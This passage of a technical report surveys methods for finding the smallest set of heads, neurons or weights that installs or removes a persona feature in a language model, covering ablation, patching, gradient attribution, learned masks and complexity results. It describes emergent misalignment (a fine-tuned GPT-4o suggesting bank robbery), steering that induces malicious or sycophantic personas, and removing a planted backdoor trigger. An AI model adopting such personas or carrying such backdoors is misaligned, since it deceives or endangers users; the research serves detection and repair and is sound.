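# Finding the smallest set of heads, neurons or weights that installs or removes a persona feature in a language model

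## What a minimal set for a persona feature is

A large language model can take on more than one character. A model that normally replies as a polite assistant may, after a suitable prompt or a short round of extra training, flatter its users, make up facts or recommend crimes, even on subjects that neither the prompt nor the training mentioned. Researchers call a consistent character of this kind a persona. Since 2025, several groups have found internal properties of models that strengthen or weaken a persona when changed, but how few of a model's parts would one have to edit to remove a persona or install one? *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026), which studied role prompts in small open models, lists this question as unresolved. Partial answers exist for attention heads, neurons and weights, though nobody has yet shown that a set is the smallest possible. The question is hard partly because it has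 no definite answer until one defines what counts as a part, an edit and a persona.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes information as moving in two directions, up through the model's layers and across tokens. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, and this running vector is called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it adds to the current residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts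 the vector into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. A neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Weights are the numbers learned in training, which stay the same for every input, while activations are the outputs of heads and neurons on a particular input. Editing weights changes the model permanently, but an edit to activations lasts only while someone keeps applying it during generation.

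Qwen2.5-7B, an open model used in much of the persona work, has 7.61 billion weights and 28 layers with 28 query heads each, according to the model card from its developer, Qwen. That makes 784 heads. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same layer and head counts. The configuration in *Reviser* (2026) lists a feed-forward width of 18,944 and a residual stream width of 3,584. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the feed-forward width, which gives 530,432 for this model. The last column below is calculated from these dimensions.

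| Unit | Number in Qwen2.5-7B | Weights in one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 784 | about 918,000 |
| Feed-forward neuron | 530,432 | 10,752 |
| Single weight | about 7.6 billion | 1 |

The figure for a head leaves out its keys and values because heads in this model share them. Each layer has 28 heads but only four sets of keys and values, so editing the key weights for one head changes them for all seven heads that share that set.

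### What a persona feature is

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines a latent persona as a collection of correlated propensities. Beckmann and Butlin use a somewhat stricter definition, in which a persona is a stable profile that one can recognise across conversations and read as a character with beliefs, values and traits. A persona feature is then the internal property of the model that, when changed, shifts the whole collection of propensities.

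Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found such a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they fine-tuned the model on bad advice in a narrow domain, such as car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Adding one direction in the model's activations, which they labelled the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report that they could also induce and suppress misalignment in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

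A persona feature differs from a single trait because it involves several traits that change together. The literature does not always follow this distinction. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) targets five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil), most of which could pass for single traits. An experiment that lowers sycophancy and measures only sycophancy shows control over that trait, but it can't show whether a persona changed, because that depends on whether other traits changed too.

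Editing a fact changes the answers to questions about one subject, whereas a persona shows up in answers about any subject. By Li and colleagues' standard, a model successfully edited to remove sycophancy may still be able to describe a sycophant, but it should no longer behave like one on request. A persona also differs from a task, which determines what the model has to produce, such as a haiku or a code review, while the persona determines the manner. Xu found some evidence that models represent the two separately, by measuring how a persona text and a task text each shift the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, across 48 combinations of persona and task. At layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, the two shifts had a median cosine of 0.17, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated directions. Their sum had a cosine of 0.82 with the shift that both texts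 produced together.

People want a small set mostly to repair a model's character. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), subtracting a trait's direction after training reversed unwanted changes of character but also made the model less capable. *Steering at the Source* (2026) suggests this happens because the residual stream mixes the outputs of all earlier layers, so a push on it also amplifies material unrelated to the persona. Editing only a few heads might avoid that. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a method that tunes about 4% of a model's heads to reduce sycophancy and preserves general reasoning better than ordinary instruction tuning does. Li and colleagues also favor editing the weights because anyone who runs an open model can remove a filter or a steering vector.

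A minimal set could also help with monitoring. Anthropic found that the activation along a persona direction predicts the character of an answer before the model starts writing it. Monitoring a few informative heads or neurons in the same way would take little compute. The size of the set is also evidence about whether a model stores a persona in one place or throughout the network.

### The problem stated formally

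Let $M$ be the model and $N$ the set of all its components of one chosen kind, for instance all 784 heads. For a subset $S$ of $N$, let $\mathcal{E}(S)$ be the set of models that one can reach from $M$ by allowed edits to the members of $S$ alone. Let $T$ be the trait score and $U$ a capability score. The removal problem is to find

$$\min_{S \subseteq N} |S| \quad \text{such that some } M' \in \mathcal{E}(S) \text{ has } T(M') \le \tau \text{ and } U(M) - U(M') \le \delta .$$

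Here $\tau$ is the threshold and $\delta$ is the tolerance, the largest acceptable loss of capability. For installation, the model starts with a low trait score, and the first condition becomes $T(M') \ge \tau$. A set that satisfies the removal conditions is called a removal set, and one that satisfies the installation conditions is called an installation set.

Li and colleagues' definition of removal fits this frame. They call a persona inaccessible at tolerance $\varepsilon$ (which corresponds to $\tau$ here) if its expected score stays at or below $\varepsilon$ for every instruction that requests the persona and every question that gives it an opening. The definition provides a test for a removal set but does not limit how many weights may change. It is also stricter than any experiment can be. Their benchmark crosses 50 unseen questions with five reworded instructions and averages the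 scores, and that average can be low even if a few prompts still bring the persona out.

The smallest set depends on the choice made for each symbol in the statement, including the unit and the token position. One head of Qwen2.5-7B holds about as many weights as 85 neurons, so three heads and two hundred neurons are edits of similar size, and a set that is small in one unit may not be small in another. Xu subtracted the persona's contribution from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B-IT at one layer and one position, the last token of the prompt. Words typical of the persona then appeared in 15 of 24 answers, against 16 of 24 without the edit and 1 of 24 when the prompt contained no persona text. Xu interprets this to mean that the model keeps attending to the persona text while it writes, so an edit at one position misses most of the persona's contribution. This is a modest result from 24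 answers by one small model, but it shows why a claim about "one place" has to specify the tokens.

A search can switch a component off by setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its output on some other input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that this choice may change which components the search returns for the same model and task. Edits also differ in how much information they contain. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B after one layer changes the model in one place, but the vector holds 3,584 numbers, or 57,344 bits at 16 bits each. Switching off ten heads changes the model in ten places, but specifying which ten of the 784 heads takes only about 74 bits. The steering vector therefore changes fewer places but contains nearly 800 times as much information. This difference matters most when installing a persona, because an edit with enough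 free parameters can write the persona into components that had no part in it before. The success of a trained edit is therefore weak evidence about where the persona was.

The threshold cannot simply be zero. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 7% of the answers from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training were misaligned. These answers came from a few narrow areas, and the model had no general malicious persona. To bring such a model's misalignment rate to zero, a removal set would have to remove more than a persona.

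The same team set the tolerance at 10% incoherent answers and raised the steering strength for each feature only as far as that cap allowed. A tighter cap would have required weaker steering, and some features might then have missed the threshold. Having no cap is worse, because an edit that ruins the model's answers can then count as a success. When Li and colleagues applied two standard unlearning methods, GA and RMU, to the impolite persona of Llama-3.1-8B, the forgetting scores were 73.7 and 75.0 out of 100, but response quality was 1.1 and 1.0. The models had stopped being rude because they had almost stopped producing meaningful answers.

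### Minimal and minimum sets

A set is minimal if leaving out any one member stops it from working. It is a minimum set if no smaller set works. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set is not always a minimum set.

Suppose a trait appears when component C is active along with at least one of A and B. We can either start with all three on and switch components off, or start with all three off and switch components on.

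| Set | Switching it off (all on at first) | Switching it on (all off at first) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | trait stays | no trait |
| {B} | trait stays | no trait |
| {C} | trait gone: minimum | no trait |
| {A, B} | trait gone: minimal, not minimum | no trait |
| {A, C} | trait gone: not minimal | trait appears: minimum |
| {B, C} | trait gone: not minimal | trait appears: minimum |
| {A, B, C} | trait gone: not minimal | trait appears: not minimal |

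Removing the trait takes one component and installing it takes two, so we can't infer the size of one set from the size of the other. The smallest set may not be unique either, since {A, C} and {B, C} install the trait equally well. A researcher who tested components one at a time would find that switching off A or B alone does nothing, and might wrongly drop both from the account. A search for a removal set can also stop at {A, B}, after confirming that both members are necessary, and fail to find that switching off C alone is enough.

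The size of an installation set also depends on the starting model. If A is already active and only C is off, then {C} installs the trait. Beckmann and Butlin give a reason to think that real models are often in this position. They argue that training on insecure code cannot plausibly teach a model malicious views on medicine, politics and dinner guests, so the dispositions must already have been in the weights, and the training only activated them. If they are right, a small installation set may only activate a much larger mechanism that the model already has.

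Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw similar distinctions for circuits, the parts of a network that suffice for some behaviour when everything else is held fixed. This report calls their locally minimal circuits "minimal" and their cardinally minimal circuits "minimum". Between the two they place subset-minimal circuits, in which no smaller selection of the members works. Their toy network has a circuit that is minimal but not subset-minimal. Its parts combine by exclusive-or, an operation in which two equal inputs cancel out. One part computes the right answer, and two others compute the same irrelevant value. The three work together because the irrelevant values cancel. Removing the first part loses the answer, and removing just one of the others leaves an irrelevant value that no longer cancels, but the circuit still works if both irrelevant parts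 are removed. A check that drops one member at a time would therefore pass the set of three, although a single part suffices.

That cannot happen if adding components never breaks a working circuit, a condition that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. They prove that, under this condition, a minimum circuit is a smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set, meaning every set that blocks all working circuits. The same holds with circuits and blocking sets swapped. In the A, B, C example, the smallest blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}, and the smallest sets that overlap with both are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are the minimum installation sets. Hadad and colleagues ran their methods on small image classifiers, and the condition may not hold for a persona in a language model.

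### Three criteria from a simpler task

The standards for judging such sets come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs a task called indirect object identification. In the paper's example, a sentence mentions Mary and John together and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The paper traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. That is 18% of the heads, but the paper reports 1.1% because it counts a head at each token position as a separate component.

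Their measure $F$ is the average gap between the model's scores for the two names, and they used it to define three criteria for a circuit $C$ inside a model $M$. The circuit is faithful if it does about as well alone as the full model does, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's $F$ of 3.56. The circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after the same heads $K$ are knocked out of both, for every choice of $K$. It is minimal if, for each head $v$ in the circuit, there is some $K$ such that knocking out $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference compared with knocking out $K$ alone.

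This last criterion is weaker than its name suggests. It admits a head that matters only once others have been knocked out, so {A, B, C} in the example above counts as minimal, because B matters once A is removed. The criterion is deliberately loose because a full explanation has to include backup heads. Knocking out all the heads that copy the right name to the output lowered performance by only 5%, since other heads took over the work. A smallest working set can leave the backups out, and a smaller circuit without them was at least as faithful as the 26-head circuit. The 26-head circuit was also incomplete as an explanation, since a greedy search found knockouts after which circuit and model differed by 87% of the original score. It also contains heads that push against the right answer, so adding a part can make a circuit worse, and monotonicity is not safe to assume even here. *Explaining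 the Explainer* (2026) uses a later version of the test, which requires that removing any one component lower performance by at least a set amount. This comes close to "minimal" as defined above.

All of these tests depend on an exact measure that is easy to compute. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives easy scoring as one reason to choose the task, since the right answer is a single token. Wang and colleagues could average the measure over 100,000 sentences.

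A persona has no right answer to compare with, because it shows across a whole reply, and two replies with hardly a phrase in common can be equally rude. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with NPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of given answers. When they applied it to the impolite persona of Llama-3.1-8B, one measure of how much of the original rude replies the model could still reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. The model had lost particular rude answers but was still rude. Counting typical words does not help much either. In Xu's test, a third of the answers contained none of the listed words even when the persona text was in place and the model was unedited.

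Most researchers have another language model grade each reply. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the judge grades 250 replies per persona from 0 to 4, and a second judge scores quality. If the replies typically differ from their mean by one grade, the average has a standard error of about 1.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and more if replies to the same question resemble each other. Some heads in the GPT-2 circuit contributed only about 1% of the total effect. If a head contributed as little to a persona, its effect would be smaller than the standard error, and leaving out one member of the set at a time could not show whether that head is necessary.

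## How components are tested and sets are searched

To search for a removal set or an installation set, the researcher repeatedly edits some components, measures the trait score and compares it with the unedited model's score. The usefulness of the result depends on the edit, the score and which sets the researcher tests.

### Ablation and patching

The three methods described earlier for switching off a component are called zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling. Testing one component on one prompt takes one forward pass, a single run of the text through all the layers. Mean ablation also needs forward passes beforehand to compute the averages.

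Ablation can change a model's score both because the model loses what the component had computed from the text and because later layers receive a value that seldom or never occurred in training. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, compared ablation methods on randomly chosen units inside the attention heads of the open model Mistral 7B. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of these units ablated, accuracy was 49.7% for mean ablation and 48.0% for zero ablation, but only 18% to 27% when the replacement values came from random text. The choice of replacement value alone therefore changed accuracy by more than 20 points.

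Mean ablation may not remove a persona that fine-tuning has given a model if the persona affects every reply, because an average over that model's own outputs still contains it. The average has to come from text without the persona or from a model without it.

Activation patching uses a value that the model produced on a related input. Suppose a model receives the same question after a persona prompt and after a neutral one. The researcher stores each head's output in one run, then repeats the other run with one head's output swapped for the stored one. If $a$ is the head's output in the run under test, $a+\delta$ the stored output and $M$ the score, the effect of the swap is

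$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

Copying a head's activation from the neutral run into the persona run tests whether the head belongs in a removal set, and copying it the other way tests whether the head belongs in an installation set. The two prompts have to line up token for token, which is easy when they differ only in a name but not when only one of them contains a persona description. Patching only the tokens of the shared question avoids this problem, but the model can still attend to the persona text at the unpatched positions.

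Patching between a fine-tuned model and the original avoids the alignment problem, because every head has a counterpart and both models can process the same text. But a head's output copied from the fine-tuned model also reflects changes in that model's earlier layers, so a head whose weights never changed can seem to carry the persona. Copying the head's weights instead tests the head's own contribution.

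### Scoring a persona

A judge model gives the most direct trait score because it grades the replies that users would see, but it also requires the most computation. A model writes one token per forward pass, so generating 250 replies of 200 tokens takes 50,000 passes. Testing each of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads individually this way would take about 39 million passes, not counting the judge's own computation.

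A forced-choice test asks the model to pick between two replies, labelled A and B, instead of writing its own. One reply is in character and the other is neutral, and the test measures the difference between the model's scores for the two letters. Each measurement takes one forward pass and has no noise from sampling or from a judge. Models may favour a letter regardless of the reply it labels, so each pair needs testing in both orders. A bigger problem is that a model could lose the ability to pick the in-character reply but still be able to write one, or the reverse.

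The log-likelihood of fixed answers comes closer to writing. The researcher chooses a reply $y^+$ in character and a neutral reply $y^-$, feeds each to the model after the question $x$, and compares how probable they are per token:

$$s(x) = \frac{\log p(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\log p(y^- \mid x)}{|y^-|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a reply. One pass per reply is enough, since the model computes the probabilities of all tokens in a given text at once. But the score covers only the chosen replies, which is the weakness that the NPO test by Li and colleagues exposed. It makes sense to search with a cheap score and to confirm the final set with a judge.

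### Gradient approximations

Forced choices and log-likelihoods have another advantage, which is that one can differentiate them. Attribution patching uses the gradient of the score to estimate the effect of every patch at once. The estimate for each component is the activation difference times the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, needed only two forward passes to record both sets of activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients for all components. Activation patching would need 784 further passes per prompt to test every head in Qwen2.5-7B.

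The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose the score is $M = a^2$ and the patch changes $a$ from 1 to 0. The true effect is $-1$, but the gradient at the start is 2, so the estimate is $-2$. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were typically about twice the true effects and only weakly correlated with them ($R^2 = 0.27$). The method fails where the gradient is zero, because the estimate is then zero whatever the true effect. This happens when the score measures how far the output distribution is from the unedited model's (the KL divergence), because the divergence is at its minimum before any edit.

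Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score and $\Phi$ is a remainder. In the example above, $H = 2$, so the correction is $+1$ and the estimate becomes exact. Computing the corrected estimate for one component takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. Zhang and Wang use the size of the correction relative to the first estimate as a reliability score, and do further work only on components where this ratio is high. Splitting the patch into $K$ smaller steps reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$, and five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

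They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature that causes the error ($r = 0.04$), and using it to correct the attribution scores produced errors above 750%. Inspecting a component on its own can therefore fail to reveal that its attribution score is badly wrong.

A gradient can also target an internal quantity, such as how far the residual stream points in a persona's direction, but a search that minimises only that quantity could return a set that leaves the replies unchanged. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of internal features in Gemma-2-2B: those behind a toxicity probe, which is a classifier that detects toxicity from the activations, and those behind the next token. Ablating the features that mattered only to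 the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the token. Ablating those that mattered only to the token changed it every time and left the probe score at 101.8. The separation may be less clean for a persona, because the probe detected toxic text in the prompt rather than a toxic character in the model, and the test covered only a single token.

### Random controls and capability checks

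Switching off ten heads might lower a sycophancy score because the model now writes worse replies. A matched random control tests for this by applying the same edit to random sets of ten heads, preferably from the same layers. The probability that the chosen set lowers the score more than every random set by luck is 1 in 100 with 99 random sets, and 1 in 5 with four.

The comparison between the chosen set and a random set needs prompts that the search did not use. Suppose that none of the 784 heads has any effect and that each measurement has a standard error of 1.6 points, the figure estimated earlier for 250 graded replies. The head with the largest measured reduction would still seem to lower the trait by about five points, purely by chance. A random set is not selected for its measured effect, so a comparison on the search prompts would be biased in favor of the chosen set.

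A capability score catches a search that removes the trait by wrecking the model, which a random control doesn't. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *SafeSeek*. They planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fixed response that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, and then searched for neurons to remove. One variant of their search cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to zero. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also fell from 72.5% to zero, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU was 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

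### Ranking and greedy addition

The simplest search scores every component alone, sorts the scores and edits the top $k$, raising $k$ until the trait score crosses the threshold. Work on single weights often ranks them by formulas borrowed from pruning. The simple search takes one test per component and a few more to choose $k$, but it assumes that the effects of individual edits add up. If head A feeds head B and ablating either removes the trait, both rank at the top, although ablating one is enough.

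Greedy addition takes account of what it has already chosen. For a removal set it works as follows.

1. Start with an empty set $S$.
2. Edit each remaining component together with $S$, and measure the trait score and the capability score.
3. Discard every candidate that costs more capability than the tolerance $\delta$ allows.
4. Add the candidate that lowers the trait score most, and go back to step 2.
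5. Stop when the trait score reaches the threshold $\tau$ or when no candidate improves it.

Choosing 17 units out of 1,008 this way takes at most 17,000 tests, while trying every set of 17 would take about $3 \times 10^{36}$. One repair of a misaligned model was on this scale. The table gives the corresponding counts for the heads of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Search over 784 heads | Sets to test |
|---|---|
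| Each head alone | 784 |
| Greedy addition of ten heads | 7,795 |
| All pairs | 306,936 |
| All triples | 80,007,984 |

With a forced-choice score on 250 prompts, all pairs would take about 77 million forward passes and all triples about 20 billion.

Searches that use little compute fail on interchangeable components, such as A and B in the earlier example when C stays on. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when A and B are on and 0 when they are off, and let the trait score be $M = a + b - ab$, which is 1 unless both are off. Turning off either one alone leaves $M$ at 1, so a ranking by individual effect gives both a score of zero, the same as hundreds of irrelevant heads. For the same reason, greedy addition finds no improvement in its first round and stops with an empty set, although turning off both A and B removes the trait.

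Gradients also miss the pair. At $a = b = 1$, the first and second derivatives in $a$ alone and in $b$ alone are all zero. Only the mixed second derivative, which is $-1$, shows that switching off both would matter. Zhang and Wang's correction leaves out these mixed terms because their number grows with the square of the number of components.

An installation test would reveal the pair, since switching on either A or B in a model without the trait produces it. But that test misses a trait that requires both components, while ablating either one would reveal it. Both tests are worth running, though even together they miss some combinations. If a trait needs any two of three components, ablating one doesn't remove the trait, and switching one on doesn't produce it.

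### Pruning from the full model

A search can also start with the whole model and remove parts. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, treats the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to a later one. The algorithm tests one edge at a time by replacing the value that edge carries with its value from another prompt, and permanently deletes the edge if the score hardly changes. Each test takes a forward pass. If A and B are interchangeable, the circuit keeps whichever the algorithm tests last.

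Syed and colleagues compared ACDC with ranking edges by attribution score on three tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits by hand. The ranking recovered those circuits better on average, although ACDC did better on one task when it used KL divergence as its score. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges that survived the ranking worked better than ranking alone. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits are imperfect, so a method could score lower for finding a real part of a circuit that the original analysts missed.

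The equivalent search for a removal set starts with every component edited and restores them one at a time as long as the trait stays absent. This finds {A, B} in the example above, because restoring either one brings the trait back. This starting point is useless with ablation, because a model with no working heads can't write anything and fails the capability check. Repairing a fine-tuned model is easier if the edit returns each component to its original weights, because editing every component then gives the original model, and the search can start from there.

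### Learned masks

A learned mask puts a gate on every component and uses gradient descent to decide which gates to close. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, had already framed circuit discovery as an optimisation problem of this kind, and Yu and colleagues apply the idea to safety-related behaviour. They give each unit $u$ a trainable number $z_u$ and multiply the unit's output by $m_u = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_u)$, which lies between 0 and 1. All gates start near 1, so the model is unchanged at first. In the basic version, training minimises

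$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x; G)\,\|\,p(y \mid x; G \odot m)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_u |m_u| ,$$

where $G$ is the full model and $G \odot m$ the gated one. The first term keeps the gated model's output close to the original on the chosen examples. The second penalises open gates, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

A gate of 0.4 leaves a component neither fully in nor fully out, and rounding it after training would produce a different model from the one that was trained. Yu and colleagues therefore round during training. The forward pass uses 1 if $m_u$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the learning, so the backward pass uses the slope of $m_u$ as if it had not been rounded. This method is called the straight-through estimator. The broken model described above came from the variant without it.

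A unit can be a single weight, a neuron, a head or a whole layer, and a search can use different units for attention and feed-forward parts. Yu and colleagues use "neuron" for any output dimension of a weight matrix, including those inside attention, so their percentages don't refer to feed-forward neurons alone.

For the backdoor, two masks were trained together. One was trained to leave a clean model that ignores the trigger, and the other to leave a circuit that reproduces the backdoor on its own. A penalty discouraged overlap between the two. Training ran for 100 rounds on 100 examples. The number of passes does not grow with the number of units, which is the main advantage of masks when the units are neurons or weights.

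Removing 0.42% of the neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut the backdoor trigger's success rate from 100% to zero on prompts from the training distribution and to 0.4% on prompts from another dataset. Accuracy stayed close to its original values, at 72.0% on GSM8K and 67.2% on MMLU. A search over heads removed 3.6% of them, about 37, and the trigger still worked on 6.6% of prompts. The circuit that could reproduce the backdoor on its own contained about 1.7% of the neurons, four times as many as removal required. Yu and colleagues also find that refusal of harmful requests depends on a small share of a model's heads and neurons. A backdoor is a narrow reaction learned in one short training run, so it may be easier to isolate than a persona.

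A mask changes all gates together, so it may find redundant components. With two soft gates at 0.9, the score $a + b - ab$ has a slope of 0.1 in each gate, and gradient descent can close both. The straight-through estimator loses this advantage in this toy case, because both rounded gates count as 1 in the forward pass, where the slope is zero. The objective also doesn't guarantee a minimum set. A different $\lambda$ or different training examples may lead to another set, and the procedure doesn't show which is closer to the smallest.

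### How hard the exact problem is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a better algorithm could find small sets without trying so many candidates. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which use the same kind of layer as the feed-forward part of a transformer, and treated neurons as the components. The table shows their results for four versions of the problem.

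| Find at most $k$ neurons that | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| change the output when ablated | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| change the output when clamped to a fixed value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| bring about another input's output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |

For an NP-complete problem, one can check a proposed set quickly, but no algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem is probably harder, because even checking a proposed set means considering every input. The ablation problem resembles searching for a set that removes a persona feature, and the patching problem resembles searching for one that installs it. A persona benchmark with a fixed list of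 prompts belongs in the middle column, while Li and colleagues' definition of an inaccessible persona belongs in the last because it covers every instruction and question.

The problems also stay hard for shallow networks. Keeping $k$ small doesn't help enough either, because under a standard conjecture no algorithm for the ablation problem has a running time bounded by a function of $k$ times a fixed power of the number of neurons. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a fixed number of neurons, or a fixed percentage, of the minimum. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of algorithm that only have to succeed with high probability or on most inputs.

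These worst-case theorems prove that the search is hard for some networks, but Qwen2.5-7B need not be one of them. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks may have some structure that makes the search easier, though they think the experimental evidence so far is against this. Their results are relevant to neuron-level search in transformers, which contain such layers, but do not directly cover sets of heads, a judge's grades or a capability tolerance. The NP-complete versions may still be solvable in practice, because one can translate them into satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist.

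Some weaker problems are tractable. One can efficiently find neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another, although these neurons need not affect the output. One can also find a quasi-minimal set for given inputs, which is a working set with at least one member known to be necessary. In Hadad and colleagues' version of this search, the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of components. The search puts the 784 heads in some order and repeatedly halves the list. The empty set fails and the full set works, so at some point in the list adding one head turns a failing set into a working one, and about ten tests locate that head. The resulting set may contain hundreds of heads that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC gives useful results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal sets, which would also explain why its circuits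 often contain unnecessary parts.

It is also feasible to check a small set that has already been found. A set of 17 components has 131,072 subsets, and one could test them all if each score took little compute. This would show whether a smaller working set exists within the 17, but not whether one exists elsewhere in the model.

### Searches with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues work out how many tests pruning needs for different guarantees. One pass through $N$ components takes $N$ tests and guarantees only that the search encounters a quasi-minimal set at some point. Repeating the pass until no single member can be removed takes on the order of $N^2$ tests and gives a minimal set. Under their monotonicity condition, a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. They also show that a stricter test can ensure this condition holds. Roughly, the circuit must keep working for every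 value that the excluded components could take over a region at least as large as the region of inputs under test.

A stricter test also matters because a circuit can pass a check on sampled inputs and still fail on others. Hadad and colleagues pruned a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Pruning with sampled inputs took 0.2 seconds and gave circuits of about 16 filters, the components of an image network, but only 46.5% of these circuits still matched the model under every small change to the image. They then repeated the pruning with a verifier, a program that proves a bound for all inputs in a region. All the resulting circuits matched the model under these changes, with an average size of 19 filters, but each took about 50 minutes to find.

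Hadad and colleagues' most useful result for minimality is a lower bound on circuit size, which follows from the link between minimum circuits and blocking sets. Their algorithm lists small blocking sets and computes the smallest set that overlaps with all of them. No working circuit can be smaller than that set. In some runs pruning found a circuit of this size, which proves that the circuit is a minimum. They limited the list to blocking sets of at most three components. For the heads of Qwen2.5-7B, such a list could require some 80 million verifications. Hadad and colleagues also say that verifiers are still of limited use on state-of-the-art models.

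## Attention heads that carry a persona

A persona has to last through a whole reply, and only attention heads move information between tokens, so they are an obvious place to look for a small set that installs or removes it. They can carry a lot of information. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers. They use this figure to argue against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that little beyond the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next. But this capacity doesn't show how few heads carry a persona. Two papers from 2026 report very different counts, three heads in one and 128 components in the other.

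### Finding heads by geometry

*Steering at the Source* studied six personas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three were harmful (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and three were matters of personality (humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist who expects every effort to fail). For each persona, five system prompts requested it and five others ruled it out. The model answered 20 questions under each prompt, which gave 200 replies. The persona's direction at any point in the network is then a difference between two averages:

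$$f(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

$T$ contains the replies under the persona prompts, $N$ contains the replies under the neutral ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation averaged over all tokens of reply $x$. Anthropic computed its persona vectors in the same way, but only for the residual stream. *Steering at the Source* also computed them for the inputs and outputs of every attention and feed-forward layer, where a layer's output contains only what that layer adds to the residual stream.

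The paper then measured the cosine between these directions at different layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona's direction in the residual stream changed slowly in the early layers, changed sharply when attention layer 20 added its output, and stayed nearly constant from there to the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same sharp change happened at attention layer 14.

Activations might change direction at this layer on any text, whether or not a persona is involved. To check, the paper tracked ordinary activations over replies to 1,000 questions from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. In Llama, these activations showed no sharp change at the layer where the persona directions turned. In Qwen, they showed a weaker version of the turn, so part of it may not be specific to personas.

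Steering gave causal evidence for the same layers. Under neutral prompts, adding the persona direction to the output of attention layer 20 in Qwen, or attention layer 14 in Llama, raised the trait score substantially. Adding it to the outputs of feed-forward layers barely changed the score. For the hallucinating persona in Qwen, the effective layer was 19 instead of 20.

To get from a layer to its heads, the paper defines a head contribution score. If $o_{\ell,i}$ is the output of head $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $W^O_{\ell,i}$ is the matrix that converts this output into a vector for the residual stream, the score is

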